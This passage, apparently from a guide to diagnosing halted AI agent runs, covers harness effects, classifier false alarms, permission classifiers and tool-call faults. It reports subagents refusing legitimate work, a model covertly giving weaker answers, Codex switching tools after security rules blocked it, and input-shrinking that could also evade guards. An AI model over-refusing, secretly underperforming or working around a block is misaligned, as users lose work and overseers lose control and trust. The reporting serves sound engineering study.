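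OpenAI had already investigated the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 7.8%, which seemed too low for one that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read through some of its games and saw that it spent a long time on every move and made little progress. They then found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

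That experiment shows that the harness mattered, but not how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published no score with only one of them changed. OpenAI also measured the length limit in tokens instead of characters, though it thinks this made little difference. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize, which does not, later found the same kind of gap in its own tests of Astra.

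Both harnesses are valid. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a customer could get by using the provider's features. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other causes problems. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that changes both the model and the harness. When both models run in the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%. A complete two-by-two table would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same games. The 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public set.

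These scores measure how efficiently the model plays, not how often a run halts. But a business harness can lose information in the same way. If the shop's harness kept only tool results and discarded the model's reasoning, then at step four the model might no longer have its reasons for concluding at step three that the refund was allowed, and it might ask the customer again.

### Shrinking the failing input

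A swap test may show that the halt depends on the preamble. But the preamble could contain thousands of words, and the engineer wants to know which ones cause the halt.

Suppose the AI system has 40 tool descriptions and one of them triggers the halt. The engineer removes 20 and runs the task again. If the system still halts, the trigger is among the 20 that remain; otherwise it is among the 20 removed. Repeating this with the suspect half narrows the candidates to at most 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, so finding the trigger takes at most six rounds, compared with up to 39 if the engineer tests the descriptions one by one.

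Removing text also shortens the request, which can prevent a halt that no particular description caused. If the preamble fills too much of the context window, both halves will run without halting. It is safer to replace the removed descriptions with harmless ones of similar length. This also keeps tools such as the customer lookup available, so the run can still reach step four, where the halt occurs.

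Intermittent halts require several runs per round. If the trigger causes a halt half the time, five runs will miss it about 3% of the time, and over six rounds the chance of wrongly ruling out the trigger at least once can reach 17%. Seven runs per round keep that chance below 5%, for a total of at most 42 runs. A round can end early if a run halts, because one halt is enough to show that the trigger is present, provided nothing else causes the same halt. For a trigger that works only 5% of the time, the same level of certainty would take 94 runs per round, or up to 564 in total. Looking first for conditions that make the halt more frequent, such as a particular kind of order, can therefore save many runs.

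Halving also fails when a trigger has two parts. Suppose the shop also sells garden supplies, and one tool looks up the concentration of pesticides while another arranges bulk deliveries. A classifier might allow either tool description alone but block a request that contains both. If the two descriptions fall into different halves, neither half triggers the halt, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the tool descriptions aren't the cause.

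Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt solved this problem for ordinary software in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). Their method, *delta debugging*, tests what happens when each part is left out as well as when it stands alone:

1. Split the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still causes the failure, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither does, split the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test the whole input without each part in turn.
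3. Whenever a smaller version still fails, discard the rest and continue from there.
4. Stop when the parts are single pieces and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

If descriptions 3 and 6 in a list of eight together cause the halt, the run does not halt with either half of the list alone, or with any one of the four consecutive pairs. The run still halts without descriptions 1 and 2, so the engineer can discard them, and then 7 and 8 for the same reason. Among the remaining four, removing 3 or 6 prevents the halt, but removing 4 or 5 does not. In one of Zeller and Hildebrandt's examples, the method reduced 95 user actions that crashed a web browser to three relevant ones.

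Delta debugging needs more tests than halving, and in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of pieces. But it handles intermittent halts better. Simple halving treats a clean run as evidence that the trigger is in the other half, so if a halt fails to occur when the trigger is present, the search continues in the wrong half. Delta debugging discards a piece only after a halt has occurred without it. A missed halt therefore leaves a few unnecessary pieces, which a second pass can remove.

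A hidden instruction, combined with the files the model had to read, may have triggered some reported refusals in Claude Code. The blog Rentier Digital describes five subagents (helper models that the main one starts) that had the same model, harness and prompt and differed only in the files they had to read first. Each time a subagent read a file, the harness added the same hidden instruction. Three of the five took it literally and refused legitimate work. The blog concludes that the refusals were deterministic, given a certain context length and reading order, but three refusals out of five don't establish that. If each subagent had an even chance of refusing, three or more would refuse half the time. Repeating each reading order several times would show whether some orders always cause a refusal and others never do.

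The halt may also have no single trigger. A classifier can add up weak signals from the whole request and block it when the total passes a threshold. If a dozen descriptions are mildly suspicious, delta debugging would end with a small set that causes the halt, but searching in a different order could produce a different set. If two searches produce different sets, the engineer should look for what the sets have in common, perhaps a subject or a style of wording, instead of rewriting a single description.

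Someone trying to get around a guard would also shrink an input until the guard no longer reacts. Anthropic says it charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. Engineers can legitimately use the procedure when the work is plainly harmless, but a request that was correctly blocked doesn't become acceptable because a reworded version gets through. The result should be reported to the provider as a false alarm or used to clarify the wording in the company's own tools.

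### The "hello!" sessions

A case from June 2026 shows how far elimination can go and where a swap test becomes necessary. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Mike Famulare reported a problem on Claude Code's public issue tracker, as issue 66657. Famulare is a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He reported that in nearly all his sessions, a safety classifier declined the first request and Claude Code switched to the older Opus 4.8. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, quotes him as saying that this happened even when he had typed only "hello!".

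The sessions continued on the other model instead of halting, but an operational run through the API without a fallback would have stopped at its first step.

*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), an article by Hyrax, which sells automated code review, reports that Famulare recorded the switch in six consecutive sessions after sending only a greeting. Anthropic had said that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. At a rate of 5%, six independent sessions would all trigger them about once in 64 million attempts, so something about his set-up, rather than bad luck, made the switch very likely.

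Famulare had typed one harmless word, and he reported that the context contained no repository content, tool calls or files. But Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code sends the preamble with every message, along with a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. Famulare therefore concluded, as Hyrax reports, that the classifier was reacting to the preamble, including the names of his connected Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. One was called `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`, and a classifier that looks for dangerous biology might well react to a name like that.

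If "hello!" was the only text Hyrax entered, the trigger was almost certainly in what Claude Code or his account added to it. The evidence that the server names were the trigger is weaker, because Hyrax describes no session in which he renamed or disconnected the servers, and other parts of the request could have contained similar words. An epidemiology server's tool descriptions probably mention diseases too. Claude Code also sends directory names and version-control status, and a disease modeller's project folder may well have an epidemiological name.

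*Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes issue 66587, in which a developer typed "hi" and Claude Code also switched to Opus 4.8. Several people reproduced it. If they had no epidemiology servers, the names of such servers aren't needed to trigger the fault. The standard parts of the preamble can't trigger it alone, because every Claude Code user sends them and most sessions went through. The two issues may also have different causes, since the developer reportedly received a greeting from Fable 5 before the switch, whereas Famulare blamed a classifier that screens the input.

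Anthropic's reply to The Register did not confirm his explanation or address the cause of his case. A spokesperson acknowledged that the company had made its safeguards too strict and said it was working to reduce false alarms in biological research. The company's documentation now supports the general idea behind his explanation. *Model configuration* warns that a switch can happen on the first request of a session, before the user has sent anything unusual, because security or biology material in the project can trip the classifier. It gives CLAUDE.md and the version-control status as examples.

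As a quick test, the documentation also suggests starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode`, which disables CLAUDE.md, the MCP servers and other customisations. If "hello!" then stays on the original model, the trigger involves at least one of the disabled items. If the switch still happens, the engineer should look at the context that safe mode leaves in place, including the directory names and version-control status.

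Safe mode disables too much at once to test the server names. For that, Famulare would have needed four versions of the same session, in an empty folder with a neutral name, on the same account and day:

| Server names | Tool descriptions | Result if the names alone are the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Switch |
| Neutral | Original | No switch |
| Original | Neutral | Switch |
| Neutral | Neutral | No switch |

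If the descriptions were the trigger, the second version would switch and the third would not. If only the first version switched, the classifier would be reacting to names and descriptions together. If all four switched, neither would be needed to trigger the switch, and the next thing to swap would be the account. Since the fault appeared in almost every session, a few repeats would be enough. Even if only 60% of the original sessions switched, five in a row without a switch would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

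Repeating the test now couldn't settle what happened in June. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Anthropic's work on the classifier since then, and users can't run the old version because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers. Even if "hello!" goes through today, the server names may still have been the cause at launch.

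## Safety guards that stop harmless work

The guard in the "hello!" sessions seems to have reacted to harmless material. Safety equipment in chemical plants has had the same problem for decades. An *interlock* is a device that prevents a machine or process from running in unsafe conditions. For example, if the pressure in a pipe passes a set limit, a sensor signals a controller, which closes a valve. Engineers call this a *trip*. The closed valve puts the plant in a *safe state*, in which the danger can't develop further.

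Spurious trips, which happen when there is no real danger, interrupt production and can also create risks. Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that people have to investigate the stop and restart the process, and can make mistakes while doing so. If an interlock trips too often, operators lose trust in it and may switch it off, which leaves the plant without that protection.

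An AI system can't always stop in a safe state. If a guard stops the headphone refund before step four, no money has moved. But if the shop's assistant handles an exchange by cancelling the old order and then placing a new one, a guard that stops it between those steps leaves the customer with no order at all.

### How voting changes the two kinds of error

An interlock can miss a real danger or trip without one. Extra sensors affect both errors, depending on how many sensors must signal danger before the plant trips. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant alone. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two of three sensors must agree. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives illustrative figures (an SIS, or safety instrumented system, is the equipment that carries out the trip):

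| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Spurious trips per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| One out of two | 0.14% | 9.0 |
| Two out of two | 6.6% | 0.0029 |
| Two out of three | 0.43% | 0.0087 |

Compared with a single sensor, one-out-of-two makes a missed danger about 24 times rarer but doubles the spurious trips, because a fault in either sensor stops the plant. Two-out-of-two nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles the misses, because one stuck sensor is enough to prevent a trip. Two-out-of-three has fewer misses and fewer spurious trips than a single sensor, but it costs more and is more complex.

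The figures assume that sensors fail independently. Ye's formula for the spurious trip rate of a two-out-of-three arrangement drops that assumption:

6(1 − β)²λ²t + βλ

λ is the rate at which one sensor gives false signals, t is the time needed to repair it, and β is the share of faults that affect all the sensors at once. With no shared faults and a repair time of 72 hours, the formula reproduces Kenexis's figure of 0.0087. If 5% of faults are shared, the spurious trip rate rises 27-fold to about 0.23, and shared faults cause nearly all of the trips.

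Guards on an AI system often work like the one-out-of-two arrangement, since any one of them can stop the run. Each added guard may catch dangers the others miss, but it also adds false alarms of its own. Requiring two classifiers to agree would reduce false alarms, though perhaps not by much if both learned from similar examples and both react to the word "killing".

### What the guards examine

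The content classifiers that screen requests and answers are AI models, smaller than the main one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and data from connected services.

When a classifier flags a request, the outcome depends on the subject and the model. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8. Risky biology requests to Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5, but Opus 5 has no fallback for biology and relies on safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract either model's hidden reasoning outright.

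Anthropic has described how it retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and what to block, and asked experts to comment on the changes. It then produced training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests includes a *safety margin*, a band of requests that the classifier blocks by design even though they are very likely harmless.

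A *permission classifier* judges what the model does instead of what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that takes the place of a person approving each action:

1. The harness allows some actions without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder.
2. For anything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
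3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the harness returns the denial and the reason to the model, which can look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and asks a person. If the run has no person to ask, the harness ends it.

The classifier blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so this is a two-out-of-two arrangement. Anthropic's measurements show the same exchange of errors as the sensors:

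| Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real action that went beyond what the user wanted (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

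The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the model's own explanations so that the model can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This also removes useful evidence. A guard of this design at the shop would receive the customer's request and the refund call, but not the policy result that allowed the refund. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had clearly asked for.

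### A small error rate over a long run

A safety guard with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can interrupt many long tasks, though that rate would be negligible in a test of single messages. If errors are independent, a run of n actions avoids every false block with probability 0.996^n. For 150 actions, that is about 55%, so about 45% of such runs contain at least one false block.

| Actions in the run | At least one false block, at 0.4% per action | At 8.5% per action |
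|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 40 | 15% | 97% |
| 150 | 45% | over 99.9% |

In auto mode, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt after a false block. If errors are independent, three false denials in a row would end about one 150-action run in 100,000. With the same classifier, a harness that stopped at the first denial would end 45% of these runs.

However, false blocks often aren't independent, because a classifier that misclassifies an action may well misclassify its replacement too. If each denial has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 14% of the 150-action runs would reach three denials in a row.

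Correlation can also concentrate the errors in a few runs. Suppose the classifier misclassifies one task in a hundred and blocks 40% of the actions in it, but makes no mistakes on other tasks. The average false-block rate is still 0.4% per action, but only 1% of runs contain a false block, and nearly all of those halt. An engineer would see one kind of task fail repeatedly, whereas independent errors would cause brief interruptions in every kind of task.

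A classifier that rereads the whole conversation is especially likely to repeat its mistakes, because the text that triggered it is still there on the next request. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the original model after a fallback may trigger another fallback for this reason.

A count of denials doesn't show how many were mistakes, so someone would have to read a sample of them to find out. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reported that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

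### Harmless questions that classifiers stopped

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful independent measurement of a content classifier, and it covers Fable 5 in its first days. Between 9 and 12 June 2026, the researchers entered 500 questions from a collection of health searches, once each. Two reviewers independently recorded whether Fable 5 answered or the request went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and a third settled the 26 disagreements. Of the 500 questions, 243 (48.6%) went to Opus 4.8.

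The fallback rate was 88.9% for cancer questions and 68.0% for infectious disease questions. It was 63.1% for questions about a patient's prospects, 95% for questions containing the word "survive", and zero for questions about treatment. Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that fallback tracked vocabulary and phrasing rather than unsafe intent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions, but it was an older and less capable model, so it needed fewer safeguards.

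The sample consisted of the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which may favour questions that begin with certain words. The result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions across all users, because most sessions aren't about health. But that average is of little use to a hospital whose runs are all about medicine.

The seconds0 probe, which used Opus 4.8 as its control, points the same way. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the classifier on Fable 5 blocked 43 (36%):

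| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The probe is an unreviewed snapshot with small samples. A difference as large as the one between school biology and virology would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 36% also depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 would block ordinary work.

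Security professionals did have trouble with Fable 5, despite the zero for computer security. CSO reported that when Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, first tried the model, his routine work on incident response and forensics went to Opus 4.8. seconds0 suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may respond to code and operations instead of concepts. If so, a test made up only of questions would miss the problem, which would appear once the model began to do the work.

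Anthropic has since changed both classifiers. In August 2026 it reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The same reduction on the 500 health questions would lower the rate from 48.6% to about 7%, but an average across Anthropic's products may not hold for that set. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Revisions can also increase false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

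### Permission classifiers and human approval

People also make mistakes when they approve actions. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests.

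The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Auto mode also did better in this test than on the 52 real cases, perhaps because those were harder. In most of its misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

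None of these figures measures harmless work that auto mode stopped. The 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the classifier, which Anthropic made stricter after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The changes reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. They may also have changed the false-alarm rate, but Anthropic's August article gives no new figure for it.

OpenAI has a comparable guard, the Auto-review mode in its coding harness, Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both guards on 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which outside text was meant to make the model do something harmful. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it.

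Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode is much harder to judge from this comparison, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. The test measured only missed attacks, so it can't show which guard stops more harmless work.

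### Security software on the machine

Endpoint security software, which is not specific to AI, can also halt a run on a company computer because it blocks program behaviour typical of intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines one week of data from June 2026, from Windows machines where Sophos software had reacted to AI coding tools. Counted by machine, rules against stealing passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for 28.8%. These are shares of the blocks, so they don't show how often a run is blocked.

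Blocking harmless work can still be correct. In one case, an add-on for Claude Code decrypted the browser's stored credentials so that the model could operate websites. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the block was correct, because the rule it triggered exists to stop exactly that action. In another case, the coding tool Cursor tried to add a script that would run whenever the computer started. Sophos blocked it and could not establish what the script was for.

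Other blocks were false alarms. One rule, more than five years old, flagged a formatting style that attackers had used to disguise commands. AI tools now write commands in a similar style, so the rule flagged them too. Sophos has adjusted it.

In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and a Sophos security rule blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another such tool, and a second rule blocked that. The harness may record only a series of failed commands, so to find the cause, the engineer has to match their times with the security software's log, which names the rule. Switching methods after a block also makes the model look more like an attacker, because Sophos treats it as a sign of a human intruder.

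Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known AI tools and leave others unchanged. The Hacker News, reporting on the analysis, recommends being strict about anything that touches stored credentials.

### A blocked investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

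In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's security research group Talos treats Hugging Face's experience as a warning to other security teams. Talos argues that guards slow defenders down while attackers choose models without them. It writes that the model refused and that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face blames the providers' guardrails, not the model, and doesn't say how much time it lost. It also writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

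This case was hard for a classifier because the text was attack code and only the purpose was harmless. A log is the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it, so the guard needs information about who is asking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* reports that OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack during a test, later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber Program.

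### The dispute over cautious settings

Complaints about Fable 5 began within hours of its release. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

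A guard that users couldn't see drew the angriest criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. For an engineer, such a guard is worse than a halt because the trace would show poor work without any refusal or fallback. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

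Anthropic argues for caution because a missed danger could be catastrophic, while a false alarm is frustrating. It found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities not available elsewhere. Harmless and dangerous work can also look alike, since researchers have to grow a live pathogen to make some vaccines. Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology blocked. It argues that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

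The argument can be written as a rule. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, M the harm from letting a dangerous request through and F the harm from blocking a harmless one, blocking is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, that threshold drops to about one in 100,000, and the classifier will block a lot of ordinary biology.

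Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Users would be right to complain about these false alarms, though the classifier might still be worth having.

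Much of the dispute is therefore about M, particularly how much harm a block prevents. Talos argues that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If an attacker can get the same help from one of them, a block prevents little harm but still delays the defender. Anthropic's case is strongest where its model can do things that no freely available model can. It claims such an advantage in biology, and in finding and exploiting software flaws with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5. The amount of harm prevented may differ between subjects, and it will change as downloadable models improve.

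Too much caution can also reduce safety, as Ye describes for interlocks that trip too often. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. One of the credential cases at Sophos came from such a session. Permission requests don't protect people who skip them, so a somewhat less strict guard with fewer false alarms may prevent more harm.

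### Telling a correct trip from a spurious one

To judge whether a guard should have stopped a step, the engineer needs to know which guard fired, what it is supposed to prevent and what text or action triggered it. The engineer also needs to know what the step would have done and whether someone with the authority to approve it had done so. A guard may be right to block a step even when the model was trying to help. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the model tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion was irreversible.

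| Blocked step | Judgment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A refund with the note "volume is killing my ears" | Spurious | Report it, and leave the note out if the refund doesn't need it |
| Deleting shared branches after a vague request | Correct | Ask the user which branches to delete |
| Decrypting browser credentials to operate a website | Correct, even if the purpose is harmless | Let the security team decide whether to permit it |
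| Analysing attack code after a break-in | Harmless work, though the guard reacted to real attack code | Apply to the provider's programme for verified users |
| A school question about giraffes | Spurious, but possibly within a deliberate safety margin | Report it, and use the fallback's answer |

Someone who doesn't need the run to finish should judge whether a block was reasonable, because a block on urgent work looks unreasonable to the person waiting for it.

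If harmless work triggered the guard, a documented fallback is usually the quickest fix. Anthropic asks users to report incorrect blocks through "Send feedback" and says it uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. Organisations that regularly do sensitive work can apply for its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval may not cover every model. For example, Opus 5.5 isn't currently in the cyber programme, although members who already use Opus 4.8 through it can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

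The shop can also stop sending material that the task doesn't need. If the refund depends only on the date and condition of the headphones, the shop can leave out the customer's remarks and any connected server that deals with something else. Disguising material that the task does need is different, because it would hide the real request from the guard.

Talos advises companies to start by measuring how often their models refuse. The shop should also check a sample of the actions that its guards allowed. A wrongly blocked refund is easy to notice, but a harmful action that the guards miss produces no complaint. If the shop reviews only blocked actions, it will mostly find reasons to loosen its guards.

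## Faults between the model and its tools

A refund can halt even when no guard has blocked it and the model has written a correct tool call. Other programs have to turn the model's text into a request to the shop's payment system and return the result to the model, and a fault in any of them can end the run.

### The path of one tool call

At step four of the headphone refund, the call goes through six stages:

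| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The serving software, which runs the model, merges the preamble and history into one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part | A marker is missing, or stray program data ends up in the conversation |
| Generation | The model writes the call between markers that separate it from ordinary text | The output reaches its length limit in the middle of the call |
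| Parsing | A program extracts the tool's name and the arguments | The call has an unexpected form, and the parser rejects or overlooks it |
| Schema validation | The harness checks the fields and types | A field is missing, or the amount is text instead of a number |
| Execution | The harness passes the arguments to the tool | Credentials have expired, the tool is too slow, a rate limit applies, or an argument changes on the way |
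| Return | The harness adds the result to the history and sends everything to the model again | The result arrives damaged, incomplete or not at all |

A chat needs only the first two stages, so a conversational test can't reveal faults in the other four. The following call asks for the headphone refund, but with an extra layer around the arguments:

```
{"": {"order_id": "48213", "amount": 89.00}}
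```

The refund tool expects this:

```
{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 89.00}
```

A person would understand both versions, but a validator that checks for `order_id` at the top level rejects the malformed call because the only field there has an empty name.

*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, collected 21 reviews of tool calls by Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6, and 17 of them described this error, an extra layer in the call. In 15, the model sent nearly the same call again after an error message had named the missing fields, sometimes with even more layers. *AgentLens* attributes the problem to a bug in the tool parser of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models, although the model appeared unable to follow the format. If the parser added the layer after the model had written a correct call, the model could not have fixed it by trying again.

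The permanent solution is to fix the parser. Until then, the shop could use another host or have its harness remove the extra layer. The harness should do this only if the field with the empty name is the only field and its contents match the full schema. Looser repairs, such as taking a missing amount from the model's message, could result in a refund of the wrong sum.

### When the template and the parser disagree

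A parser can also miss a call without reporting an error. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, served a small open programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with vLLM, a widely used serving program. They sent it 200 requests from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and combined two templates with two parsers. One pair followed the general guidance for the Qwen2.5 family, and the other was made for this particular model. The table shows how many of the 200 responses produced a call that the harness could use:

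| | Family template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Family parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

This is an extreme interaction, in which replacing only the template or only the parser brings no improvement. An engineer who tried each alone might wrongly rule out both.

With the family settings, 166 of the 200 responses contained a tool call in readable form, but there were no server errors, so the model seemed never to attempt one. On the benchmark's simple Python tasks, a small program that searched the original 100 responses recovered 97 calls that fitted the schema, and 92 of them passed the official checker. The official score on these tasks had been 0.00, and it rose to 0.96 with the matching template and parser.

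The model wrote its tool calls without the markers that the parser required. The parser had no bug in the usual sense. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 first responses from all their experiments and found none that the configured parser wrongly rejected.

A larger model would not have made the assistant use its tools. The researchers tested five sizes of the model with the mismatched settings, each on 100 programming problems. The server reported no calls at any size, while the number of responses with an apparent call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest. A pattern-matching program counted these responses and was right in 36 of 40 cases that people checked, so the true figure for the largest model may be closer to 72.

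Repairing the interface doesn't guarantee that the model will complete the task. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the matching settings raised the number of executed tool calls from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small model could now use the shop's tools but still handled customer requests poorly.

Some serving software prevents malformed calls by *constrained decoding*, which limits the model to words and symbols that fit the schema. In another of Wang and Sang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to call a tool that tested its code, but in 22 of 100 tasks it tried to call the function it had just been asked to write. A strict setting that allowed only the real tool eliminated these errors and raised the number of solved tasks from 44 to 61.

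Constrained decoding can also turn a visible fault into a hidden one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes how Qwen3-32B, while writing an unusual file path, gave a control marker a higher probability than the correct character. One serving program allowed the marker, which ended the model's turn mid-call. Another, llama.cpp, enforced the grammar and produced a well-formed call with one character missing from the path. A schema check would accept that call because the path is still text.

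### Calls that change after the model has written them

Coding assistants often act through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A command can pass through several programs before it reaches its target, and each may interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test` and may fail.

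*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools altered a model's commands, using 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex had run on Windows for six developers at one company. Running the commands again could have caused damage, so the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what reached it. Claude Code's Bash tool had altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences (characters with a special meaning, such as a backslash followed by a letter) or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. One component also cut off long arguments at about 8,200 characters.

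These faults are hard to find in a trace, which usually records the call and the result but not what the tool received. In this study, diagnoses based on the trace attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the path between the model and its tools had caused more than half of them. One fault can also hide another. On one path, 38 of 69 failures became visible only after the researchers repaired an earlier step, so an engineer should repeat the whole test after each repair.

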